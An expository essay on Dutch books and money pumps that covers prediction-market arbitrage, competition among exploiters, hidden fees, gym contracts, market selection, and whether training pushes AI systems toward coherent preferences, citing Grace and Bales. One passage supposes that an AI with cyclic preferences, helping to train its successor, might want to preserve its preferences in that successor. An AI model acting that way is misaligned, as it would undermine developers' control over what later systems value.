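Suppose YES shares in three candidates cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. A trader who buys all three pays 95 cents and receives $1 whoever wins. If they instead cost 50, 35 and 20 cents, he can buy the NO shares for 50, 65 and 80 cents. He pays $1.95 and receives $2, because two candidates must lose. In both cases he makes a Dutch book against the market, with a guaranteed profit of 5 cents, because the YES prices don't add up to $1.

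However, the sure loss falls on the sellers as a group. If three people sold the YES shares for 45, 30 and 20 cents, one of them will lose money and the other two will gain. Together they received 95 cents and will have to pay $1. Each may have coherent beliefs and just disagree with the others about the election.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such inconsistencies in Polymarket questions that closed in the year to April 2025. Of the 1,578 markets with several outcomes, 662 had prices that at some point did not sum to $1.

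Inconsistencies between separate markets, such as one on who will win a state and another on the margin of victory, are harder to find. Saguillo and colleagues sorted markets by topic and closing date, then asked a DeepSeek language model to list the combinations of answers that could occur together. They counted two markets as related if the answers in one ruled out some answers in the other. For the American election of November 2024, they checked 46,360 pairs. The model marked 1,576 as related, but after automatic and manual checks, only 13 met their definition of an arbitrage opportunity. Many of the rejected pairs had a weaker connection, but betting on them would not have guaranteed an exploiter a profit. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

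Saguillo and colleagues estimate that traders made about $39.6 million from all these inconsistencies. About $29 million came from markets with several outcomes and $10.6 million from YES and NO shares in a single outcome. Only about $95,000 came from related markets, where detection was hardest. The most successful account made $2 million in 4,049 transactions, and the top ten together made $8.2 million, or 21% of the total.

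The total probably overstates sure profits by a lot, because the study treated an account's purchases within about an hour as parts of one trade. A person who buys YES at 40 cents, then buys NO at 50 cents after some good news, is then certain to make 10 cents. But he took a risk between the two purchases, and he may only have been lucky or well informed.

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, used stricter criteria and found only $291,424 for the same year. They counted only cases where a trader assembled a full set of shares within ten minutes, or bought shares within about ten seconds before using Polymarket's converter, which exchanges certain shares for money before the event is over. They also excluded trades in YES and NO shares of a single outcome, because Polymarket treats these as two views of the same list of orders.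 These criteria may miss slower arbitrageurs, but they come closer to what a Dutch book requires.

The converter lets someone with a NO share in each of three candidates exchange them for $2 at once. It doesn't work on YES shares, so someone with all three has to wait for the result. In samples from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing on the YES side and only 36 on the NO side. Other differences between the two sides may contribute, but the pattern suggests inconsistencies are much rarer when an exploiter can collect the profit immediately.

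### How fast exploiters act, and what stops them

Arbitrage between Ethereum's pools and ordinary exchanges is almost continuous. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified 7.2 million such trades between August 2023 and March 2025. That is about 1.7 per block of transactions, and Ethereum processes a block every 12 seconds. They estimate that 19 trading operations took $233.8 million, or about $32 a trade, and that three took roughly three quarters of it. The true profits are uncertain because only the blockchain half of each trade is visible. Schlegel (2025), in *Arbitrage with bounded liquidity*, warns that estimates are too high if they ignore what arbitrageurs pay to trade on the exchange.

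Polymarket is less consistent. Of 624 episodes of mispricing that Gebele and colleagues timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Most of the others ended within about a minute, with medians of 16 seconds on the YES side and 8 seconds on the NO side, though the NO figure rests on only five episodes. Even 50 minutes is short compared with the 47 trading days for which the stock market gave part of 3Com a negative value.

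Capital still matters for the most lucrative trades. A flash loan can't pay for the half of a trade that takes place on Binance, and the price may change before the trader completes it. Trades that fit into one transaction avoid both problems but earn much less. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) studied Arbitrum, a faster network connected to Ethereum that sells traders priority access. Profits from single-transaction arbitrage would not have covered the price of that access, but profits from trades that also used outside markets could have.

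Traders pay for priority because only the first to reach a stale price can profit from it. On Ethereum, they pay the firms that assemble blocks to put their trades near the front. Wu and colleagues found that traders who worked exclusively with one such firm paid it most of what they made, and sometimes lost money overall. According to *To Wait or To Probe* (2026), bots on faster networks often submit trades before it is clear whether the trades will be profitable, and the opportunity may already be gone.

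On Polymarket, a trader may also be left with an incomplete set of shares. Suppose he buys YES shares in two candidates for a total of 75 cents, and the price of the third rises from 20 to 30 cents before he can buy it. The full set would now cost him $1.05, but if he stops and the third candidate wins, he loses his 75 cents. Swaps between pools don't carry this risk when they are all in one transaction, because the network cancels all of them if one fails.

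In all these markets, the inconsistent party is a program or a crowd, not an agent with preferences. Even the cycle among the three pools exists only between programs that run separately. The people who fund them may have consistent preferences and accept some losses to arbitrage in return for fees.

A pool is also an unusually easy target because it publishes its prices and has to trade with anyone who pays them, like the ideal bettor who announces his odds and promises to accept every bet. A person, or an AI agent with a trading account, could keep their preferences private and refuse the next offer, so an exploiter would probably need much longer to find a cycle in those preferences than in the prices of three pools.

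## Does competition among exploiters protect the incoherent party?

A person can lose nothing by an otherwise expensive mistake if enough sellers compete for their business. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save his life and so values it at $10 million. He pays the ordinary price, because a seller who asked for more would lose the sale to another. But if he thinks that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, his mistake will cost him a great deal. So an exploiter can meet all four conditions and still make no money, because rivals who also meet them can reach the same victim.

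Competition among exploiters helps the victim only if they compete by offering him better terms. On Ethereum, arbitrageurs race to trade with liquidity pools at stale prices. They pay much of their profit to the firms that assemble blocks, and the people who fund the pools get none of it.

### Two traders and an impatient customer

Laibson's main example has a consumer called Naif, who has money to spend on three days. If each of his units stands for $100, she starts with $300 for the first day, $200 for the second and $100 for the third. On day one she wants to maximise

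ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are her spending on each day, and the logarithm makes each extra dollar worth less than the last. On day two she wants to maximise

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

So on day one, she cares equally about days two and three. On day two, she cares twice as much about that day as about day three. She doesn't expect this change, so on day one she thinks she will stick to her plan.

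A trader with no rivals can exploit her. On day one he offers her $291, $146 and $146 in place of what she has. She values the two plans equally, so a cent more would persuade her to accept. On day two she wishes she had more to spend at once, so she also accepts his offer of $184 now and $92 tomorrow in place of the two sums of $146.

| | One trader | Two rival traders |
|---|---|---|
| Naif's money at the start | $300, $200, $100 | $300, $200, $100 |
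| After the trade on day one | $291, $146, $146 | $300, $150, $150 |
| After the trade on day two | $291, $184, $92 | $300, $200, $100 |
| Traders' total profit | $33 | $0 |

With one trader, Naif ends up with less money on every day. He makes about $17 on the first trade and $16 on the second.

Suppose there are two traders, who can both move money between days at no cost. The first trader's offer on day one adds up to $583, in return for $600. His rival could win the trade by offering her $590 and still make $10. The bidding stops when they offer her the full $600, which she divides into $300, $150 and $150. On day two they bid in the same way for the $300 she has left, and she takes $200 and $100. She has changed her mind as before, but she is back where she started and has paid nothing.

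Both traders have to be present each time. If the rival arrives only on day two, Naif ends up with $291, $194 and $97 by the same calculation. If he leaves after day one, she ends up with $300, $189 and $94.

Knowing that she will change her mind would also protect her. Laibson shows that a single trader can't make any money from someone with the same preferences who knows this, because she judges his first offer by what it will lead to.

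### What the theorem covers

In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version of this result. They consider an economy that lasts for several periods and is competitive, meaning that all markets clear and everyone does what seems best to them at the going prices. In such an economy, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces her endowment (what she started with). This holds however wrong her beliefs about her own future behaviour are, and whatever her preferences, provided they are time-separable. Preferences are time-separable when the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each date, so that how much she enjoys tomorrow's dinner does not depend on what she ate today.

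In the example, the idea of the proof is to track Naif's total. At competitive prices, a dollar on one day costs a dollar on another, so every trade leaves her with $600. Any plan that gave her less on one day and no more on the others would total less than $600, so no series of these trades can lead to it. A trader could move her to such a plan only by offering worse terms than the market, and then a rival would outbid him.

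The full theorem is harder to prove because consumers' own demands determine the prices, which may change from one day to the next. Even in a competitive market, someone can lose money by selling at one price and buying back at a higher one, and the bookkeeping alone doesn't rule this out.

The theorem also protects only the endowment, and a consumer can become worse off even if its total stays the same. Laibson gives the example of someone who has Naif's preferences but knows that she will change her mind. She starts with $250, $200 and $150 for days one, two and three. If she did nothing on day one, she would move $33 from day three to day two, leaving $233 and $117. She therefore spends more on day one and ends up with $300, $200 and $100. On each day, she would have preferred her original endowment. Her inconsistent preferences have made her worse off, although she still has $600 in total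 and no trader has profited from her.

If competition does protect incoherent consumers, it also removes a reason for them to change. Naif gets her original endowment back, so she has no loss to learn from. Her purchases don't reveal that she is inconsistent either, because someone who always gave the three days fixed weights of 3, 2 and 1 would end up buying exactly what she buys. Laibson and Yariv therefore say that the absence of Dutch books does not, by itself, distinguish standard preferences from non-standard ones.

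### How small fees bring the loss back

In an earlier version of the paper, *Safety in Markets* (2004), Yariv and Laibson found that Dutch books are plausible in markets with transaction costs, but only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour.

Suppose that every trade costs Naif $3. On day one she pays the fee and divides the remaining $597 into $298.50, $149.25 and $149.25. On day two she pays another $3 to undo part of that trade, leaving $197 for that day and $98.50 for the next. She has less than her original endowment on all three days. She thought she was paying for a lasting improvement, and would have kept her original plan if she had known that she would undo part of the first trade.

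The fee might only cover a broker's costs, in which case nobody has profited from her. She is much like the traveller who keeps taking taxis around three cities. Competition can lower a fare to what the journey costs, but not to zero. So if people are wrong about what they will want later, ordinary trading costs can be enough to cause a loss, however many rivals there are.

### Which incoherent preferences the theorem leaves out

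The theorem does not cover the agent with three pieces of fruit. Naif can rank every plan open to her on any given day, and her rankings conflict only between days. The fruit agent's preferences form a cycle at a single moment, so it cannot rank its options. At some prices it may have no favourite among the things it can afford.

Competition would still help this agent. If two fruit traders undercut each other, the $1 fee falls towards the cost of making a swap. At a fee of one cent, the agent loses three cents a round instead of $3. But a lower fee can also start a pump that a higher fee would prevent. An agent that would pay only 60 cents for an improvement refuses every swap at $1 but accepts every swap at one cent, so it keeps swapping indefinitely.

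Time-separability also excludes many people whose enjoyment of something depends on what they had before, as with habits. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, say that consumers whose tastes change are in general vulnerable to Dutch books. But they say a consumer is also protected in a market if she would buy the same things whether or not she foresaw her change of taste, and if some single, unchanging utility function would also lead her to buy them. Naif meets this condition too, because her utility is logarithmic. Selden and Wei also report that Gabrieli and Ghosal showed that an economy may have no competitive equilibrium if preferences over time are not transitive, in which case a theorem about equilibrium can't show that anyone is protected.

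The theorem allows mistaken forecasts of one's own behaviour, but it does not deal with betting odds that break the laws of probability, which are a different kind of error.

### Who gains from hidden fees

In the theorem's economy, Naif knows the price of everything she buys, but many actual customers do not. Laibson describes a printer on sale for $29.99, including the first set of cartridges, that would use $2,400 worth of ink over four years at 500 pages a month. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought the printer.

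The economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson studied such costs in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006). Laibson's slides illustrate their argument with a bank. Suppose that an account costs the bank c to provide, and that a fraction α of customers are naive and end up paying extra fees of φ that they did not think about when they chose the bank. The other customers avoid the fees by taking a little trouble, which costs them e. If competition reduces the bank's profit to zero, the price p of opening an account must satisfy

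p + αφ = c, or p = c − αφ.

Suppose an account costs $100 a year to provide, the fees come to $80, and avoiding them takes effort equivalent to $10.

| Share of customers who are naive | Price of an account | What a naive customer pays | What an informed customer pays, including trouble | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $100 | no such customers | $0 |
| 50% | $60 | $140 | $70 | $0 |
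| 20% | $84 | $164 | $94 | $0 |

If everyone is naive, the bank returns all the fee income through a lower price, and customers pay what the account costs to provide. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) call this result "safety in markets" in *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, a survey of research on how firms deal with customers' mistakes. In their model, competition helps naive customers more than rational ones. If the account is worth $150 to each customer, a bank with no rivals charges $150 to open one and then collects another $80 in fees.

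When only some customers are naive, the bank still makes no profit, but the informed customers receive part of what the naive ones lose. Each naive customer loses more when fewer customers are naive. Heidhues and Kőszegi report that, in Britain, people who repeatedly paid overdraft fees had considerably lower incomes than other bank customers, and that a judge called the combination of free accounts and high overdraft fees a "reverse Robin Hood exercise".

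An honest rival can fail to win over naive customers by explaining the fees. Suppose a new bank tells them about the $80 and offers an account for $100 with no extras. If half the customers are naive, anyone who understands the message does better by staying with the old bank, avoiding its fees and paying $70 in all. The new bank has paid to educate its rival's customers and gained none of them, which Laibson calls the curse of education. With these numbers, its offer becomes attractive only when fewer than one customer in eight is naive.

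Banks can keep some of the money if they can't lower their prices far enough to return it all. Suppose all customers are naive, and the fees bring in $150 from each. To return all of it, the bank would have to pay people $50 to open an account, and plenty of people would take the $50 and never use the account. To avoid attracting them, the bank keeps the price at zero and makes $50 on every ordinary customer. Heidhues and Kőszegi add that customers' suspicion can have the same effect. If people think a very low price must have a catch, no bank dares to offer one. They think some limit of this kind could explain why credit-card lenders earned far more than other banking businesses despite apparently strong competition, as the economist Lawrence Ausubel found in an influential 1991 study.

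Sometimes the customer loses money and nobody gains it. If an account costs $100 to provide but is worth only $90 to a customer, she shouldn't have one. Yet if all customers are naive, the price is $20, which looks like a bargain, and she ends up paying $100. She loses $10, and the bank gains nothing because her payment only covers its costs. Heidhues and Kőszegi's calibration suggests that as much as half of the American credit-card market might consist of such wasteful use, though they describe the exercise as provocative and say the answer depends on how demand and supply respond to prices.

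Mark-ups also fall slowly as competitors are added when customers misjudge how good each product is. In a model by Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, each customer's opinion of each product contains a random error, and she picks the one that seems best. With normally distributed errors, going from ten firms to a hundred lowers the mark-up over cost by only 39%. Even with a million firms, the mark-up is about a third of what it was with ten.

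Most of these models assume that customers learn nothing from the offers they see. *Competitive Markets with Imperfectly Discerning Consumers* (Antler and Spiegler 2025) studies customers who try to guess the hidden charges from the advertised prices, each using their own, possibly mistaken, theory. In this model, the hidden charges are lower than they would be if customers drew the right conclusions, but the total price is higher.

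### Gym members who rarely go

Contracts can also exploit people's changes of mind. In *Contract Design and Self Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) argue that firms design contracts around customers who misjudge how much they will use a service and underestimate how likely they are to renew. Their theory predicts delayed charges and switching costs, which they find in industries including credit cards, mobile phones, mail order and health clubs.

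In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs over about three years. At two of the clubs, a member could pay $70 to $85 a month under a contract that renewed automatically until she cancelled, pay the price of ten months for a one-year contract that then expired, or buy ten visits for $100.

People who chose the monthly contract and had no subsidy from their employer went to the gym an average of 4.36 times a month in their first six months. They paid about $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 with the ten-visit pass. Four fifths of them would have saved money with the pass. Over their whole membership, they lost an average of $614, or 43% of the $1,423 they paid, while people who had chosen the annual contract lost nothing on average.

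Many monthly members also kept paying after they stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of her contract, which cost her $187. Cancelling required only a letter or a trip to the club. DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that someone with standard preferences and accurate beliefs, who did not expect to go again, would put off cancelling for about four days at most. Monthly members had paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet after a little over a year they were 17% more likely than annual members to still be members. A year later, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

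The researchers surveyed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall and asked those who used a health club how often they expected to go in the following month. Their average answer was 9.5 visits, while members in the club records averaged 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a $70 membership would cost about $7.40 a visit and would be a good choice. The comparison is rough because the people in the mall did not belong to the three clubs, but the gap is large.

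Overconfidence is therefore a good explanation, though it may not account for the whole $614. Some members may have known they would go less often if each visit cost $10, and paid the flat fee to encourage themselves. That would be a reasonable purchase, but it doesn't explain why people overestimated their visits or were slow to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier think pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings.

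The gym member resembles Naif in a market with transaction costs. When she joins, she wants to exercise often and doesn't expect that on most evenings she will prefer to stay at home. Cancelling takes a little effort, and she keeps believing that she will do it soon. Her case therefore has the two ingredients that Yariv and Laibson identified, transaction costs and a wrong belief about one's own behaviour. But her loss isn't a pure Dutch book, since she did get some exercise for her money.

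She lost the money despite strong competition. Of 97 health clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed around Boston, 87 offered a monthly contract that renewed itself. If competition holds down the clubs' profits, the benefit probably goes to the members who go most often. Someone who goes 20 times a month on an $80 membership pays $4 a visit, and the members who stay at home help cover the cost of those visits.

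### A seller who need not know why it works

A gym owner can make money from members' inconsistency without noticing it. Suppose the owner of two clubs lets memberships expire at one and renew automatically at the other. After a year the second club has earned more, so he uses automatic renewal at both. He may believe that members like the convenience, but they lose as much as they would if he had studied their psychology.

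Online sellers can run this kind of trial in an afternoon. Laibson describes an experiment in which the economists Hossain and Morgan held 80 auctions on eBay and varied the shipping charge at random. They received an average of $7.54 when shipping was free and $10.14, including shipping, when it cost $3.99, because bidders did not lower their bids enough to offset the charge. A seller who tried both versions would keep the shipping charge, even without knowing why it earned more.

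This seller falls between a standing offer and an active exploiter. His price plan is open to everyone, like a taxi fare, and nobody designed it around a particular customer. But unlike an ordinary fare, it has survived partly because customers make mistakes.

The four conditions are quite different for the gym owner. He doesn't have to detect incoherence, because his accounts show which plan earns more, and he can find that plan by trial and error instead of designing it. He already has the capital, because he runs a business that also serves customers who make no mistakes. A single signature gives him repeated access by letting the gym charge a member's card each month, whereas the fruit trader has to arrange every swap. The member loses money by doing nothing, but the agent in a money pump has to keep agreeing to trades.

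The figures from the three clubs are consistent with this account, but also with an owner who understood overconfidence. Some sellers do more than try things out. Laibson cites research by Ru and Schoar, who found that credit-card lenders mailed less educated people offers with low introductory rates and high late fees. This is closer to active exploitation, although a lender could arrive at it by recording which offers made money in which neighbourhoods. In the models that Heidhues and Kőszegi survey, firms only have to predict how customers behave on average.

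A seller who works by trial and error can find only mistakes that many people share. Automatic renewal is profitable because many members put off cancelling, which raises a club's revenue enough for the club to notice. If one member in ten thousand had cyclic preferences among the sauna, the pool and the squash court, no trial would reveal them, and she could keep them without paying more than anyone else.

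Competition can even spread a plan of this kind. In the bank example with half the customers naive, a bank that gave up its $80 fees would have to charge $100 for an account while its rivals charged $60. Naive customers would think they were $40 worse off than with a rival, and informed customers would know they were $30 worse off. The bank would have to bring back the fees or lose its customers, whatever its owners thought of the fees.

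## Can selection or training punish incoherence without an exploiter?

A gym owner can keep whichever contract earns more without knowing why it works. A similar process can favor coherent agents without an exploiter. If incoherent agents' preferences make them waste resources, they may shrink, go bankrupt or die, and less wasteful agents may take their place.

The pressure may be extremely weak, though. The agent with cyclic preferences that gets one random offer a day from among 100 goods loses about $3.65 a year. If it starts with $10,000 and keeps losing the same share of its wealth each year, it takes about 1,900 years to fall to half the wealth of an otherwise identical rival. An exploiter who picked the offers would take $365 in the first year and could do the same damage in about 19 years.

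### Traders who believe the wrong odds

Economists have studied this kind of selection most closely in financial markets. The market selection hypothesis is that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) describes a version that also covers prices, in which inaccurate traders' beliefs eventually stop affecting prices. Economists first applied this kind of argument to firms, according to *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008). Milton Friedman wrote in 1953 that a business that does not maximise its returns will tend to lose resources, whatever its managers intend.

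Blume and Easley give a simple model of how a market could do this to traders. In a version with invented numbers, two traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin by buying claims that pay $1 on heads or $1 on tails. One knows the coin is fair, and the other thinks heads has a 60% chance. Both have logarithmic utility, so they divide their money between the two claims in proportion to the probabilities they assign to heads and tails.

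If each has $100, the informed trader spends $50 on each claim, while the mistaken one spends $60 on heads and $40 on tails. Together they spend $110 on heads and $90 on tails, so a claim on heads costs 55 cents and a claim on tails 45 cents. The mistaken trader gains $9.09 if the coin lands heads and loses $11.11 if it lands tails. These outcomes are equally likely, so he tends to fall behind.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Mistaken trader's share of the wealth | Price of a claim on heads |
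|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55.0 cents |
| 100 | 11.5% | 51.1 cents |
| 200 | 1.7% | 50.2 cents |

The informed trader takes his money by buying whatever looks like good value at the market price. She doesn't have to know what he believes, or even that he exists, and she doesn't plan a series of trades, so she doesn't meet most of the conditions for an active exploiter.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives the general version. It shows that a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs if markets are complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. If all the traders are equally patient and at least one has correct beliefs, those who persist in false beliefs eventually lose their whole share of the wealth. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013)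 gives a counterexample to one of the paper's theorems, about when traders survive if they learn and differ in patience. The coin example doesn't depend on that theorem.

Patience can make up for a false belief. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

log β − I,

where β is the trader's discount factor, which with logarithmic utility is the share of wealth saved each period, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. For a coin with a true chance p of heads and a trader who thinks the chance is q,

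I = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero for the informed trader and 0.0204 for the mistaken one. If she saves 95% of her wealth after each toss and he saves 98%, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.041. He therefore ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price of a claim on heads settles at the wrong value, near 60 cents.

### When mistaken traders survive

A mistaken trader can also end up with most of the wealth if nobody can bet against him. Blume and Easley describe two traders who save by buying an asset that doubles their money. One knows this, but the other thinks it triples his money, so he saves more. The informed trader's share of their joint wealth falls from a half at the first date to about 2.5% at the tenth. In a more complicated version, the result reverses once the traders can bet directly on the asset's return. In 2000, investors who thought Palm's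 shares were too expensive had a similar problem because they couldn't borrow enough shares to sell.

Economic growth can also protect false beliefs. In 2006, Kogan, Ross and two co-authors analysed economies in which prices can stay wrong in the long run even if markets are complete and traders are equally patient. Blume and Easley attribute this to the lack of an upper limit on total resources in these economies. In their simplified version, growth at rate g lowers each trader's index by γg, where γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to that trader. A trader with a high γ who expects to be richer later has less reason to save now. If g is 3% per toss, and γ is 2 for the informed trader and 1 for the mistaken one, growth lowers her index by 0.03 more than his. His false belief lowers his index by only 0.0204, so he wins.

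In an earlier model by De Long and colleagues, mistaken traders could earn higher average returns than informed ones. In a 1991 paper, they studied whether such traders survive. As Blume and Easley describe the paper, overconfident traders take too much risk in a market where outside forces set the prices. Almost all of them fall behind, but a lucky few get rich so quickly that the group's share of the wealth rises.

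Blume and Easley think this argument misuses the law of large numbers, and their coin-betting model shows why. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a correct bet pays double. An informed trader puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, while an overconfident one puts 80% on heads and 20% on tails. Leaving aside what they spend, her wealth grows by an average of 4% per toss and his by 12%. But in a typical ten tosses, with six heads and four tails, she gains 22% and he loses 57%. His high average comes from rare runs of heads. An economy with infinitely many traders always contains enough people who have had such a run, but in any real population the runs eventually end and the overconfident traders' share of wealth shrinks towards zero. Blume and Easley seem to be right about the very long run, but in a large population that could take a long time to arrive, and a lucky few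 could hold a lot of wealth in the meantime.

These models concern false beliefs, and we can infer very little from them about incoherent preferences, because Blume and Easley assume that every trader maximises expected utility. The mistaken trader's beliefs obey the laws of probability, and an incoherent trader might do better than he does. Imagine someone who thinks heads and tails each have a 60% chance and divides his money in proportion to those numbers. He puts half on each claim and does exactly as well as the trader who knows the coin is fair. A bookie who knew his beliefs could sell him both claims for 60 cents each and make a certain 20 cents, but at market prices his incoherence costs him nothing.

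### Company boards and hungry birds

Selection among firms may not make them coherent either. Blume and Easley report Dutta and Radner's result that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in the end, while firms that follow some other rules have a chance of surviving for ever. After a long time, practically all the surviving firms may be ones that did not maximise profits.

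The philosopher Adam Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that company boards face ruthless competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each member's own preferences are consistent. Bales infers that the cycles do little harm in practice or that voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Boards also rarely vote on the same three options repeatedly, so a cycle may lead to only one poor decision.

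Animals that waste food or energy leave fewer offspring, so we might expect evolution to have removed cyclic choices. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come close to satisfying the conditions of expected utility theory, while humans violate them in various ways. In 2001, however, Waite reported intransitive choices by grey jays, and in 2007 Houston, McNamara and Steer showed that seemingly intransitive choices can maximise an animal's fitness, meaning its expected success in surviving and reproducing.

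An invented example, which is not theirs, shows how cyclic choices could help an animal. A bird feeds from three bushes, and each bush is equally likely to hold any of three numbers of berries:

| Bush | Possible numbers of berries | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

Each day only two of the bushes have ripe fruit. The bird picks one, a rival takes the other, and whichever eats more wins a nesting site. A beats B in five of the nine possible combinations, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five. The bird does best by choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, which wins 56% of the contests. If every pair of bushes is equally common, a bird with a fixed ranking can win at most 52%.

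Evolution would therefore favour the cyclic habit. The bird's underlying goal is consistent, since it always prefers to win the site, and the value of a bush depends on which bush the rival gets. Similarly, Broome's Maurice judged staying at home differently depending on his alternatives. Someone could still pump the bird if it kept the habit when no rival was present and would give up a berry to switch bushes. If the bird never meets such an offer, there is no selection pressure against the habit.

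### Which pressures act on an AI system?

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, names several ways incoherence could lead to change in an AI system, none of which requires an active exploiter. The system might notice the problem and reform its own preferences. Its designers, or a selection process that rewards success, might make it more coherent, or coherent systems might outcompete it.

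Her example is a software assistant that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that can't be used in the mornings, $1 more than the ordinary one. All three offers could come from a public price list. A user or maker who sees the bills has a reason to change how the assistant chooses, and so does the assistant itself if it wants to save money.

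Grace was replying to Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence arguments tell us nothing about what an AI system will do, because any behaviour can count as maximising some utility function. On this view, the assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. Grace answers that coherence depends on what happens inside an agent as well as on what it does. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other is arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second car to drive off once the couple has settled the argument. Similarly, an assistant whose preferences conflict is likely to change, even if some utility function fits its past behaviour.

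This is a better answer to the problem of the contented traveller than offering him more taxi rides, if someone can look inside the agent and identify its preferences. Grace admits it's not obvious what would count as a preference there.

Grace also argues that becoming coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, meaning that it more consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Suppose an agent treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones. Becoming coherent is more likely to settle it on a value of about twelve than to give it some strange new desire. The agent will want much the same things as before but waste less in getting them. This is plausible, though she presents it as a guess. She also says that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that it has evidently not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

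Bales examines a stronger claim, that highly capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. The argument for this claim is that an agent that violates any of the axioms of expected utility theory is open to a money pump, and that developers will remove all such weaknesses as they work to make AI systems competent.

He finds that the first step fails for at least one axiom. Continuity requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C would trade a certain B for a gamble between A and C if the risk of C were small enough. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to avoid a risk of one in a billion. Each payment reduces the risk of C, so it isn't a certain loss for nothing, though it may look foolish.

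Bales's objection to the other step is that an AI system gains nothing from being immune to exploitation that never happens, and that anyone who wants to take advantage of it can use fraud, threats or better information instead. Complete immunity also takes effort that could go into other skills, such as financial reasoning, and following the theory exactly may take more computation than any system can manage. A system with cyclic preferences that helps to train its successor may even want to keep the cycle, because a coherent successor would lack at least one of those preferences and might then pay for a swap that the original system considers a mistake.

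He does allow that an agent can lose without an exploiter if ordinary events lead it through a bad series of choices. But he thinks this justifies immunity only in the situations the agent is likely to meet. The case for complete immunity depends on adversaries, because an adversary could look for any inconsistency, including one that ordinary events would never expose.

Grace and Bales disagree less than their titles suggest. Bales accepts that development will probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation, and Grace does not claim that it will push them all the way. Both leave open how strong the push is, which depends a good deal on how people train the systems.

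### What does training reward?

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This can correct a cyclic preference sooner than a money pump can. Suppose developers train an agent to trade fruit, and score an apple as $3, a pear as $2 and a quince as $1, plus any cash the agent holds. If the agent pays $1 to swap its apple for a quince, its score immediately falls by $3. Training can discourage that swap even if the agent never completes the cycle.

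The agent would become coherent in this case because the score already contains a consistent ranking. But the same training would penalise a coherent agent that liked quinces best. Grace describes a similar case, in which an AI system consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays and buys one for $15 when its owner would have refused to pay $13. The system is coherent, but its owner still has a reason to change it. Such training pushes an agent to agree with the score, which makes the agent coherent only in the choices that the score covers.

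Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, report a real example. They trained a language model with 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3 family, to bargain for products listed on Amazon. The seller was another copy of the same model, which a program prevented from selling below cost. The two had up to six rounds to agree on a price, and neither knew the other's limit. If they reached a deal, the buyer's score was

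(budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|,

so paying its whole budget earned it 0 and paying only the seller's cost earned it 1. Walking away also scored 0. If the buyer offered more than its budget, the negotiation ended with a score of −1.

In one test, the buyer had $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its full budget, which left it no gain. The trained model opened at $10 and bought the cologne for $30, scoring about 0.79.

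Across 128 products not in the training data, the average score rose from 0.0126 before training to 0.7664 after. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 0.4021 with its reasoning set to high. Liu and colleagues also tested the models against sellers told to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost every offer.

| Seller's manner | Untrained buyer | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
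|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.013 | 0.766 | 0.402 |
| Begging | −0.017 | 0.695 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | −0.158 | 0.499 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | −0.369 | 0.117 | −0.001 |

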